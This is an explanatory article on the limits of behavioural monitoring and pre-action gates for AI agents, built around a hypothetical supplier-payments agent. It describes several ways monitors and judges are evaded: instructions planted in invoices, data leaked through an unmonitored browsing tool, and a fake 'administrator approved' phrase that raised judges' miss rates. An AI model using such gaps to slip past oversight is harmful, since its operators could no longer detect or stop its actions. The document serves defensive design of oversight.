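# Limits of behavioural monitoring for non-deterministic AI agents

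## What behavioural monitoring of an AI agent is

Behavioural monitoring is a security technique that records what a person or program does on a computer system, compares the record with a model of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ. Companies have used it on employees' accounts for years, and researchers and security vendors are now extending it to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change outside systems. An agent is non-deterministic, meaning that it can act differently each time it runs the same task, so its normal behaviour is harder to define than a clerk's or a server's.

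The company that runs the agent, its operator, needs to know what it can conclude when the monitor raises an alarm and when it doesn't. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the agent may have followed the rules or broken them in ways that look ordinary.

### The agent, the tool call and the run

A company might put an agent in charge of paying its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the agent reads it, looks up the supplier in the company's records, checks the amount against the purchase order, requests a transfer from the bank and files a receipt. Each of these steps is a tool call, in which the language model writes the name of a function and its input values, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model.

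Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a study from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, put the process in one line:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, T)$$

The agent uses its policy $\pi$ to choose the next action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t$ of earlier actions and their results, the objective $G$ and the set of available tools $T$. A special "finish" action ends the task. The policy's inputs correspond roughly to the context, which is everything the model receives when it chooses an action: instructions, earlier steps, memory, retrieved text and tool results. Much of this comes from outside the company, such as the text of an invoice. Liu and colleagues identify tool results and users' instructions as the two main sources of abnormal behaviour. A tool result may be wrong, or it may contain a planted command to disregard earlier instructions.

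A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finish, including all its tool calls. The payments agent makes 10,000 runs a day of about 20 tool calls each, or about 200,000 tool calls in total. Two of the day's runs, or one in 5,000, contain a violation, which is behaviour that breaks a rule or exceeds the agent's authority. These figures are invented, and a real operator does not know how many runs contain a violation.

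### From event to response

Monitoring works as a chain, and each step has only what the step before it passes on.

Behavioural monitoring starts with recording what the agent does. Liu and colleagues collect tool calls at a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools, and keep each call's input, output and position in the sequence. They record only this much because operators often cannot access an agent's detailed prompts or internal reasoning. Recording more also costs more. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents check new clients, and argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical. Even a bank willing to pay would find the data scattered among parties that do not share it. Recording produces a time-ordered list of events, grouped by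 run.

Software then turns the list into features, which are numbers or categories that later steps can compare. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists sequences of tool calls, resource use and the form of outputs as features. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives concrete examples from company networks: a job that contacts a network destination for the first time, a person who opens an unfamiliar dataset, and a volume of calls far from its average. For the payments agent, features might include the number of calls in the run, the amount paid and whether the supplier's bank account is new. Later steps can't recover what the features leave out. If the software doesn't extract the invoice number, for example, no score can reflect that the agent paid the same invoice twice.

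The operator fits a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, to the features of past runs. This can be as simple as an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread around the average). Liu and colleagues build a more structured baseline. Their software works out from past runs which tools come before which and which may swap places, then tests the order of the calls in each new run and whether the calls make sense together. In their example, an agent that directs patients at a clinic sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, which can pass the first test and still fail the second.

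*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) builds its baseline only from successful runs, so that nobody has to label failures. But a successful run isn't necessarily compliant. A payment that went through without the approval it needed may well count as a success, and would then help define normal behaviour.

The next product is an anomaly score, which measures how far a run or action departs from the baseline. Suppose past runs of the payments agent average 20 tool calls with a standard deviation of 4. A run of 34 calls is (34 − 20) / 4 = 3.5 standard deviations above the average. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* applies similar arithmetic to the model's activations, the several thousand numbers inside the network just before it acts. It computes a distance for every step and gives the run the score of its least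 normal step, so that ordinary steps don't average out an unusual one. A tool error, or text unlike that of trusted runs, raises the final score further. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a log of tool calls does not provide.

A threshold determines whether a score raises an alarm. With the threshold at 3, the run of 34 calls raises an alarm, but a run of 30 calls, which scores 2.5, does not. *Structural Baselines* sets its threshold from trusted runs alone. These runs can show how often normal behaviour would raise an alarm, but not how many violations would score below the threshold.

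The alarm goes to a reviewer together with the recorded run. At the bank Srikumar and Nguyen describe, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of the field as well as practice in sorting alerts. Part of the review can be automated. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft system whose automated investigations use signals of abnormal behaviour to strengthen or weaken other evidence, rather than treating them as verdicts.

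Depending on what the reviewer finds, the operator may suspend the agent, withdraw its credentials, ask the bank to recall a transfer, or dismiss the alarm. The money may already have left by then, so some operators also use gates, which are checks that allow or block an action before it takes effect.

### Unusual behaviour and forbidden behaviour

An anomaly is behaviour that is statistically unusual compared with the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. A violation may be unusual or routine. The payments agent's behaviour can therefore be an anomaly, a violation, both, or neither.

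| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Pays a regular supplier's monthly invoice, which matches the purchase order. No alarm. | Pays a regular supplier the usual amount for an invoice it already paid last week. No alarm. |
| **Unusual** | Pays the yearly insurance premium, a very large sum, to a new account, with the finance director's approval. Alarm. | Sends the suppliers' bank details to an outside address. Alarm. |

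An anomaly monitor flags the insurance premium and misses the double payment. Changing the threshold does not help. If the features are amount, supplier, account and number of calls, the second payment of an invoice gets the same score as the first, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every routine payment the company makes. The operator could add a feature that records whether the invoice number has appeared before, but that is in effect a rule against paying twice, which someone can write only after thinking of the problem.

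Behavioural monitoring has always had difficulty detecting misuse that resembles normal use. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) distinguishes the masquerader, who uses another person's password, from the legitimate user who misuses their own access. The masquerader's activity is added to the real user's, so it should show up as odd hours or abnormal volumes. The legitimate user's records may show nothing abnormal. According to the study, small misuse, such as printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two extra records, "would not be detected under any circumstance", although the transfer of very many records should be. An agent using credentials issued by its company is closer to the legitimate user. Monitoring would miss one double payment among 10,000 runs but would probably detect four hundred in an afternoon.

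*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), which discusses employees who turn against their employer, argues that telling malicious activity from merely unusual activity requires reasoning about the person's role, the current task, the data and the wider organisation. Rules and learned models therefore produce far more false positives than analysts can review. Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. Vaccaro's *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, an early paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that an anomaly may indicate an intrusion, a serious human error or malicious behaviour by a legitimate user.

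*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines security incidents as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policies and standard practices. It notes that many incidents are innocent, such as when someone mistypes a system's address and connects to the wrong one. This definition suits AI agents well because we can decide that an agent broke a rule without first settling what it intended.

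Before anyone reviews it, an alarm shows only that a run differs from past runs by more than a set threshold, measured on features that someone chose. No alarm means the difference was within that threshold. To conclude anything about violations, the operator also needs to know what share of violations raise an alarm, what share of compliant runs do, and how common violations are.

### Rules and language-model judges

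Operators can also use an older method, which matches behaviour against known bad patterns whether or not it is unusual. *Dynamic Reasoning* includes such rules, for instance an alert when one person or program is denied access five times within ten minutes. For the payments agent, a rule might flag any transfer above a set amount that lacks an approval number. A rule against paying an invoice twice would catch the double payment, even if it looked ordinary. The *NIDES Final Report*, on an intrusion-detection system from the Californian research institute SRI, describes explicit rules as more efficient than statistical anomaly detection against attacks that exploit known weaknesses.

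Rule-based monitoring misses failures that its rules don't cover. Liu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive set of rules takes extensive manual effort to write and still leaves gaps. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar case against relying on built-in restrictions alone, since designers can only restrict failures they predict, and monitoring is meant to catch the rest. This is a good reason to have an anomaly detector, but it doesn't show that unpredicted failures will look anomalous.

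A newer method gives a language model the record of a run, called its transcript, and asks for a verdict. For example, *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks on computers, instructs the model to compare a suspicious item with its nearest match and with harmless peers, cite concrete operations, and answer "anomaly" or "benign" with a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions add that a mismatch alone is not enough. A model given the company's payment policy could in principle clear the insurance premium and flag the double payment, provided the transcript includes the earlier payment. But its verdicts can be wrong, and someone has to measure how often, because the model's stated confidence does not establish its error rate.

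Judging every run also takes a lot of computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic, the AI developer, cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. A payments operator could arrange its monitor the same way, with an anomaly score first and a judge second, but the anomaly score would not flag the double payment, so the judge would never receive it.

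### From audit trails to agents

The 1980 study by James P. Anderson Co. started from a customer's audit trails, time-ordered records of computer activity that came from its accounting system. The study was based on the idea that an analyst could work out "normal" ranges from such records and look for departures from them. Its proposed unit of analysis was the job or session, a stretch of computer use with a well-defined beginning and end, much like an agent's run. In 1986 Dorothy Denning proposed a general model for intrusion detection that keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new audit records with it, updates it when necessary and reports anomalies.

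By 2007 the approach was established enough for NIST to describe it in official guidance, the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. NIST issued a draft revision in 2012 but later retired the draft, and no final version has replaced the 2007 guide. The commercial vocabulary came from the research firm Gartner, which published a market guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014, according to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*. Gartner's definition covered insider threats, targeted attacks and financial fraud. In 2015, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, Gartner widened the term to "user and entity behavior analytics" to include servers, routers and other devices.

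AI agents are the latest entities on that list, and they fit the older profiles badly. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, notes that employee profiles rely on regular hours, familiar applications and known locations. An agent may legitimately work at three in the morning and contact dozens of services within seconds. The piece recommends a separate baseline for each agent, so that a finance agent's use of the accounting system counts as normal but its use of the personnel system may not. It also recommends checking whole sequences of actions, since individually legitimate actions can do harm together. The author has a commercial interest, but the argument about working hours and volumes holds regardless.

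The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* found no work in its collection that directly addressed anomaly detection at the level of execution. The closest was one paper on monitoring tool use. *TraceAegis* and *Structural Baselines* both attempt such detection, so the gap is narrower than the survey suggests, but they are research methods, not finished products. Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments. By their figures, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

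## Preventing an action compared with detecting it afterwards

A gate can block a transfer before a payments agent makes it, whereas a monitor that reads the log can react only afterwards. The delay matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as disclosing a secret.

Even if the operator puts a gate in front of every action, the gates can guarantee compliance with only some kinds of rule. A guarantee here means a statement that holds for every run within stated assumptions. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory long before AI agents existed.

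### Safety properties

A safety property is a rule whose every breach shows in a finite stretch of behaviour, so that nothing the program does later can repair it. "Never pay an account that is not on the approved list" is a safety property, because any run that breaks it contains a particular forbidden transfer. "Every supplier eventually gets paid" is not, because after any number of days without a payment the agent could still pay tomorrow. In symbols, a set $\Gamma$ of permitted executions is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside the set satisfies

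$$\exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the execution and $\tau$ is any continuation. In other words, after some finite number of steps, no continuation can make the whole execution acceptable.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and most operating-system access controls do. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps taken so far, not about future steps or other runs the program might have produced, so it must judge each run on its own. It must also stop a run whose beginning is unacceptable even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before taking that step. If it rejects a run, it must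 do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these three requirements is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a mechanism can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting.

Secrecy is also hard to enforce, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have sent had the secret been different, and a single run does not show that. A mechanism can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no messages after reading a file", for which it only has to track whether the program has read a file. However, this rule also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a policy that permits no actions prevents all forbidden actions but also prevents all useful work.

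The converse does not hold, because no such mechanism can enforce every safety property. Consider a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A breach can be detected after a finite time, but the mechanism could prevent it only by stopping the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this limit to the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can control from actions that it can only observe. If an action it can only observe breaks the policy, the mechanism detects the breach but cannot prevent it.

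Basin and colleagues compare two rules that look alike. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A mechanism can enforce it by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking logins until the time is up. The second requires a delivery within three time units after every request. A run without a delivery still complies after three ticks but breaks the rule on the fourth, and a mechanism cannot block a clock tick. They therefore require that, for a rule to be enforceable, every breach must be caused by a controllable action, meaning one the mechanism can block.

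For the payments agent, the gate can enforce "make no transfer to a supplier within 24 hours of a change to its bank details", but not "pay every invoice within 30 days". The operator's control also depends on where the gate is placed. A direct debit that a supplier collects from the company's account does not pass through the gate that handles the agent's transfer requests, so the operator can only find out about it afterwards, unless the bank provides its own control.

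### What a gate on an agent can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents that call tools. The gate receives each proposed call and the history of calls that went through, then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. To enforce a policy, the gate must be sound, meaning that the calls that go through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters a call in a compliant run. Otherwise, a gate that blocks everything would count as enforcing the policy.

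Ray's theorem states that a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can keep track of whether the behaviour so far is acceptable. (The theorem excludes policies that permit nothing.) It takes certain yes-or-no facts as given, such as whether an account is on the approved list, so the gate will enforce the list even if the list is wrong.

Half of the proof describes how to build the gate, which tracks the current state of the policy and refuses any call that would lead to a forbidden state. Refusing is always safe in the proof's model because a blocked call has no outside effect.

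The other half shows why the gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though every beginning of that run could still continue into a permitted one. The gate must decide on each call using only such a beginning, and transparency requires it to allow the call, so it allows the entire forbidden run.

A spending cap shows the recipe at work. Suppose the company lets the agent pay any one supplier at most €50,000 a day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each supplier $k$ and day $w$, and allows a transfer of amount $v$ only if

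$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$$

where $c$ is the cap. Four proposed transfers to the same supplier might go as follows.

| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €30,000 | Allow | €30,000 |
| €15,000 | €45,000 | Allow | €45,000 |
| €10,000 | €55,000 | Block | €45,000 |
| €5,000 | €50,000 | Allow | €50,000 |

The gate doesn't need a baseline of the agent's usual behaviour. Its soundness guarantee holds for every possible sequence of proposals, even if the agent is non-deterministic or has been hijacked by an instruction planted in an invoice. A behavioural monitor has no such guarantee, because its detection rate depends on which violations occur and what they look like.

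The guarantee holds only if the clock is trustworthy, every transfer passes through the gate, and the agent cannot change the counter. With 10,000 runs a day, many runs will overlap, so they must share one counter and update it one at a time. Otherwise two runs could both read the day's total as €30,000, each pay €15,000, and bring the total to €60,000. The cap also does not prevent a fraudulent payment of €49,000.

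Before relying on a rule, an operator may also want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule if the rule language has two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. For a more limited language that covers caps, quotas and revoked access, a program can always answer, though it may need a lot of computing time. This is a practical reason to keep gate rules simple.

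### A payment that nobody confirms

Ray gives "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" as an example of a rule that no gate can enforce. If the gate blocks the agent's first payment, it may block a run that would have included the confirmation, which breaks transparency. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money has gone. The gate can't step in later either, because a confirmation could always still come.

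A more powerful kind of monitor can sometimes overcome this limitation. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, describes edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect. The monitor releases the actions once the sequence is complete. It could hold the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then release both.

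A monitor can pretend to carry out an action before deciding whether to allow it, but only if it can fake the action convincingly. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the recipient can't reply to an email they haven't received. The same applies to a payment that is confirmed by the supplier's receipt.

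Overlapping payments are also a problem. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that always opens a new resource before closing the last one, so something is always open. A monitor that must preserve the order of actions never reaches a point where the whole sequence is complete and ready for release. A company that makes thousands of payments a day and wants a separate confirmation for each could easily be in this position.

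The operator can often replace the rule with a similar one that a gate can enforce. "Make no payment without prior approval" and "make no new payment to a supplier while an earlier one lacks a confirmation" are both safety properties, though neither is equivalent to the original rule. The second limits the problem to one unconfirmed payment per supplier, but it will delay some legitimate payments. Alternatively, the operator can allow the payments and have a monitor report any that remain unconfirmed after three days.

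### Reacting to an instantaneous event

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. They describe the paper, dated 22 August 2026, as preliminary and its parameters as illustrative. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but write in their own names.

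They model an irreversible action, such as a wire transfer that goes out, as an event that takes no time and arrives at random with an average rate $\Lambda_c$. The probability of at least one such event in a period of length $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda_c T}$$

A system that reacts only after detecting an event cannot prevent one that happens instantaneously, so the formula has no term for the number of monitors, their thresholds or their powers to intervene. At a hypothetical rate of one event per 1,000 days, the probability of at least one event in a year is about 31 per cent, however good the monitoring. If the company makes some actions unavailable to the agent and this cuts the rate by 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 3.6 per cent.

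Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. In the chapter on a single agent, Nagaraj and Lee assume that only prevention, not review, reduces catastrophic harm. They then prove that no combination of review and reversibility can keep extreme losses within a set limit. The proof is useful for showing that partial measures don't add up to a solution, but it cannot show that review fails to intercept the action, because it assumes this, as the abstract openly states.

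An earlier simulation in the same chapter assumes instead that reviewers have a 0.9 probability of blocking each harmful action they examine. The chance of a catastrophe then falls as review capacity grows, but with review alone it levels off at about 6.6 per 10,000 episodes, or roughly 660 catastrophes a year if there are a million sessions annually. These numbers, like the rest, are illustrative, but they support the more moderate conclusion that fallible review reduces irreversible harm without eliminating it.

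The simulation is often the better description for AI agents. A transfer may take effect instantly, but the agent has to propose it first, and software can hold the proposal for as long as a reviewer needs. The assumption that review cannot intercept the action fits a monitor that reads the log after the call has run, but not a gate that reviews the call before it runs.

The formula also holds only if the monitor does not affect the rate of irreversible events. That is doubtful when a harmful action takes several steps. For example, the agent has to read the suppliers' bank details before it can send them to an outsider, so an operator who detects this read and suspends the agent can prevent the disclosure. Whether the operator can act in time depends on how long detection and containment take.

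Nagaraj and Lee support their case with existing practice. Trading desks enforce limits before an order goes out instead of relying on a later check to catch an oversized trade, and a company may remove a customer-service agent's power to make payments instead of monitoring how the agent uses it. These examples favour deciding before an action over reacting after it. They don't show that controls must be in place before the system starts, because the trading limit is a check that runs on every order while the system operates. The remaining claim, that a reaction beginning after an irreversible action cannot prevent it, is narrower but hard to dispute. For reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can work if detection and reaction together are fast enough.

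### Rules that need judgement

Preventing an action, instead of detecting it afterwards, requires a gate that can identify which actions to stop. A spending cap is easy to enforce because the gate only adds and compares numbers. Ray contrasts it with a rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can look up the recipient, but there is no exact test for whether the text contains personal data, because that depends on what the text means. For example, a complaint that mentions "the manager who was off sick in May" may identify someone without naming them.

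The gate therefore needs a judge, typically another language model, which will miss some violations and stop some harmless emails. The gate still acts before the email leaves, which is an advantage over reading the log afterwards, but it no longer guarantees that the rule holds. A monitor makes the same two kinds of error, and Ray derives the best trade-off between them for a given judge. If the payments agent attempted two violations a day and its gate used a judge that missed 5 per cent of them, the gate would let one through about every ten days.

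An experiment in Ray's paper shows that such gates can stop attacks but also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. An agent built on a small language model worked through 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two judge-based gates. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes. The stricter gate cut this to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. The lighter gate intervened in 12 per cent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. The models were small, and stronger judges may do better, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but are a poor guide to how a current system would perform.

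Attackers can also influence a judge through the text it reads. In a separate test, Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already given approval. The phrase would have no effect on a spending counter, but it raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

Human approval has the same problem, because people also make mistakes. Ray's theorem applies only to an approver who never lets a violation through.

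Many rules combine checkable facts with judgement. A gate could stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice by allowing only one payment per invoice number. This works if the number comes from a reliable database. If the language model reads the number off a scanned page, or the supplier sends the same bill again under a new number, someone has to judge whether two invoices are the same.

### Approving a whole program

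Agents also write programs. The payments agent might write a script that pays a month's invoices and submit the whole script for approval. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks cannot both be complete.

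For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no method can confirm compliance for every safe program. A program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could confirm every safe program would therefore settle every such puzzle. That would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so whether it ever opens the safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled.

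Confidentiality and the duty to answer every request are harder cases, because a gatekeeper can't confirm all violations either. An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a program that has stopped publishing looks the same from outside as one that is slow.

A time limit helps in principle, because if only the first million steps matter, the gatekeeper can run the program for that long and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any check that is always correct takes about as long as the full limit. The practical alternative to classifying every program is to keep a checkable list that contains everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. For instance, a company might accept only payment scripts built from a few templates that its staff have examined.

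Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem concerns the worst case and does not give a probability of harm or show that deployed agents fail. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle comes from programs designed to cause trouble and rarely from typical ones.

The theorem does not conflict with Ray's either. A gate on tool calls checks each transfer against the spending cap when the script requests it, so the gate does not have to predict what the script will do. The operator can therefore run a script that nobody has proved safe and still enforce the cap.

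### Removing a permission

An operator can enforce some rules without prediction or judgement by removing the agent's ability to break them. If the payments agent has no tool for sending email, nobody has to decide whether its emails contain personal data. If the bank accepts the agent's credentials only for transfers to registered suppliers, a planted instruction to pay someone else will fail however persuasive it is. Schneider connects rules of this kind with the Principle of Least Privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs for its task.

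Removing a permission stops the agent from doing any legitimate task that needs it, and does not prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. The payments agent has to be able to pay, so it can still pay the wrong amount to a registered supplier. The operator must also find every way the agent could cause the forbidden effect. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all.

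*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter that checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent puts sensitive data into a web address and passes it to the browsing tool, which the filter doesn't cover. McCann treats what a system can do and what its controls cover as two separate boundaries, and the danger lies in actions the system can take that the controls don't cover. The paper, which the company Mashin published in April 2026, concludes that monitoring fails structurally and that better monitors won't fix it.

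One of its arguments rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Like Pérez-Acle's theorem, this limits attempts to approve programs in advance. A gate can still check whether the next transfer exceeds a cap, because this doesn't require analysing the program. McCann's own proposal relies on the same fact.

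Another argument is that a monitor can observe actions but not prevent them. McCann adds that a monitor that can block actions is a "governance boundary" rather than a monitor. This makes the claim true by definition, so it has little bearing on products that combine alarms with blocking.

In the numerical argument, a monitor is assumed to cover 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act. If actions are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ actions goes unobserved is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63 per cent for 100 actions. For the payments agent, which makes 20 calls per run, the probability is 18 per cent, so about 1,800 runs a day include an unobserved call. Most unobserved calls are harmless. If each of the agent's two daily violations were a single call, and the monitor missed calls at random, it would miss about seven violations a year.

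Gaps in monitoring aren't random, however. If the monitor doesn't cover the browsing tool, it misses every call to that tool, and an attacker who discovers this can send all the stolen data through it. The monitor could miss none of the violations or all of them, and the operator can't use the formula to determine which.

McCann's alternative is to separate computing from acting. The agent's code can only produce a structured description of the action it requests, and a single checkpoint decides whether to carry it out. This is a good design because it guarantees what Ray assumes, that every call passes through the gate. But it doesn't solve the problem of judgement. An agent with permission to send email can still send personal data, and the checkpoint will allow it because the agent has the right permission. McCann concedes that such a system would faithfully enforce a bad policy, that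 most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding, and that layers of ordinary checks can be safe enough for many uses. The argument is therefore a stronger case for routing all actions through one point than against monitoring.

### What detection adds

An operator has reasons to monitor even with good gates in place. The table shows what monitoring would still have to detect under four rules for the payments agent.

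| Rule | Control before the action | Left to detection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends no email | Remove the email tool | Messages sent by a route nobody had noticed |
| At most €50,000 per supplier per day | Counter and clock | Wrong payments below the cap |
| No personal data to outsiders | Judge that makes errors | Disclosures the judge missed |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No exact control possible | Confirmations that are overdue |

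Detection can also reveal harm that no rule anticipated. If nobody had thought to write a rule against duplicate payments, no gate would stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice. An anomaly monitor would probably miss it too, but the company might find the error when it reconciles its accounts or when the supplier returns the money. Detection here includes audits and complaints as well as alarms.

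When harm is reversible, detecting it allows the company to repair it, for example by asking the bank to recall a transfer. Detection can also limit the harm from an irreversible action. The company can't undo the disclosure of a password to an outsider, but it can change the password before the outsider uses it. It can also suspend the agent, because the conditions that led to one disclosure may well lead to another.

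The operator can then turn each discovery into a rule. Once the company knows about the duplicate payment, it can add the counter for invoice numbers, so that a gate can prevent a problem that monitoring could find only afterwards. The operator can also review a sample of the calls that a judge allowed to estimate roughly how many violations the judge misses.

Gates also need monitoring because they change how an agent behaves. A blocked agent may try another way to finish the task. Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. The stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. An operator who tested the lighter gate only on records of the agent running without it would have missed those 22 attacks.

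## Why an agent has no fixed pattern of normal behaviour

An anomaly monitor can only be as accurate as its baseline of normal behaviour, whereas a gate that enforces a spending cap needs no record of the agent's past behaviour. A good baseline is hard to build for an AI agent because the agent's behaviour varies. The payments agent may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, and it should treat different invoices differently. An operator can remove some of this variation with better software, but much of the rest comes from the agent adapting to each case, which is why operators use one.

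### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token $i$. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\theta}}$$

The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

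A tool call is also a string of tokens, so one unlikely token can change which tool runs or what input it receives. The chance of leaving the usual path grows with each step. If the payments agent had a 97 per cent chance of making its usual call at each of 20 steps, and the steps were independent, about 54 per cent of runs ($0.97^{20}$) would follow the usual path to the end.

The operator can often set the temperature to 0, but this may make the agent worse at its job. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, the temperature made no significant difference. Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, with DeepSWE-preview's success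 rate ranging from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent.

Some of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025, explains how this affects identical requests on shared hardware. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can control or predict. The same batch normally gives exactly the same result, so the post rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

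The lab sent a model the same request for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City, and the texts diverged further from there. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model, even after some optimisation.

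LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this approach. A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation, while one that rents a model needs the provider to do it.

Even a deterministic agent, which gives the same answer to the same context, may not behave the same way from one invoice to the next, because no two invoices produce quite the same context. A different date or a longer supplier name could lead the agent to take different steps.

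Model updates change behaviour for every task at once. An operator can avoid them by staying on a fixed version, if the provider offers one, but then misses the improvements and has to move when the provider withdraws that version. The change can be large. DeepSWE-preview is the model Qwen3-32B with further training on coding. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both models in the same surrounding software, each at its recommended temperature, and measured success rates of 34.4 per cent for DeepSWE-preview and 23.9 per cent for the original. After an update of this size, the old baseline no longer describes the agent that the operator is running.

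The remaining sources of variation are all parts of the context.

| Part of the context | How it might change what the payments agent does | What the operator can hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The finance department lowers the amount that needs approval | The wording, until the policy changes |
| Memory | The agent has noted that a supplier often sends invoices twice | Everything, by erasing the memory after each run, which also loses the warning |
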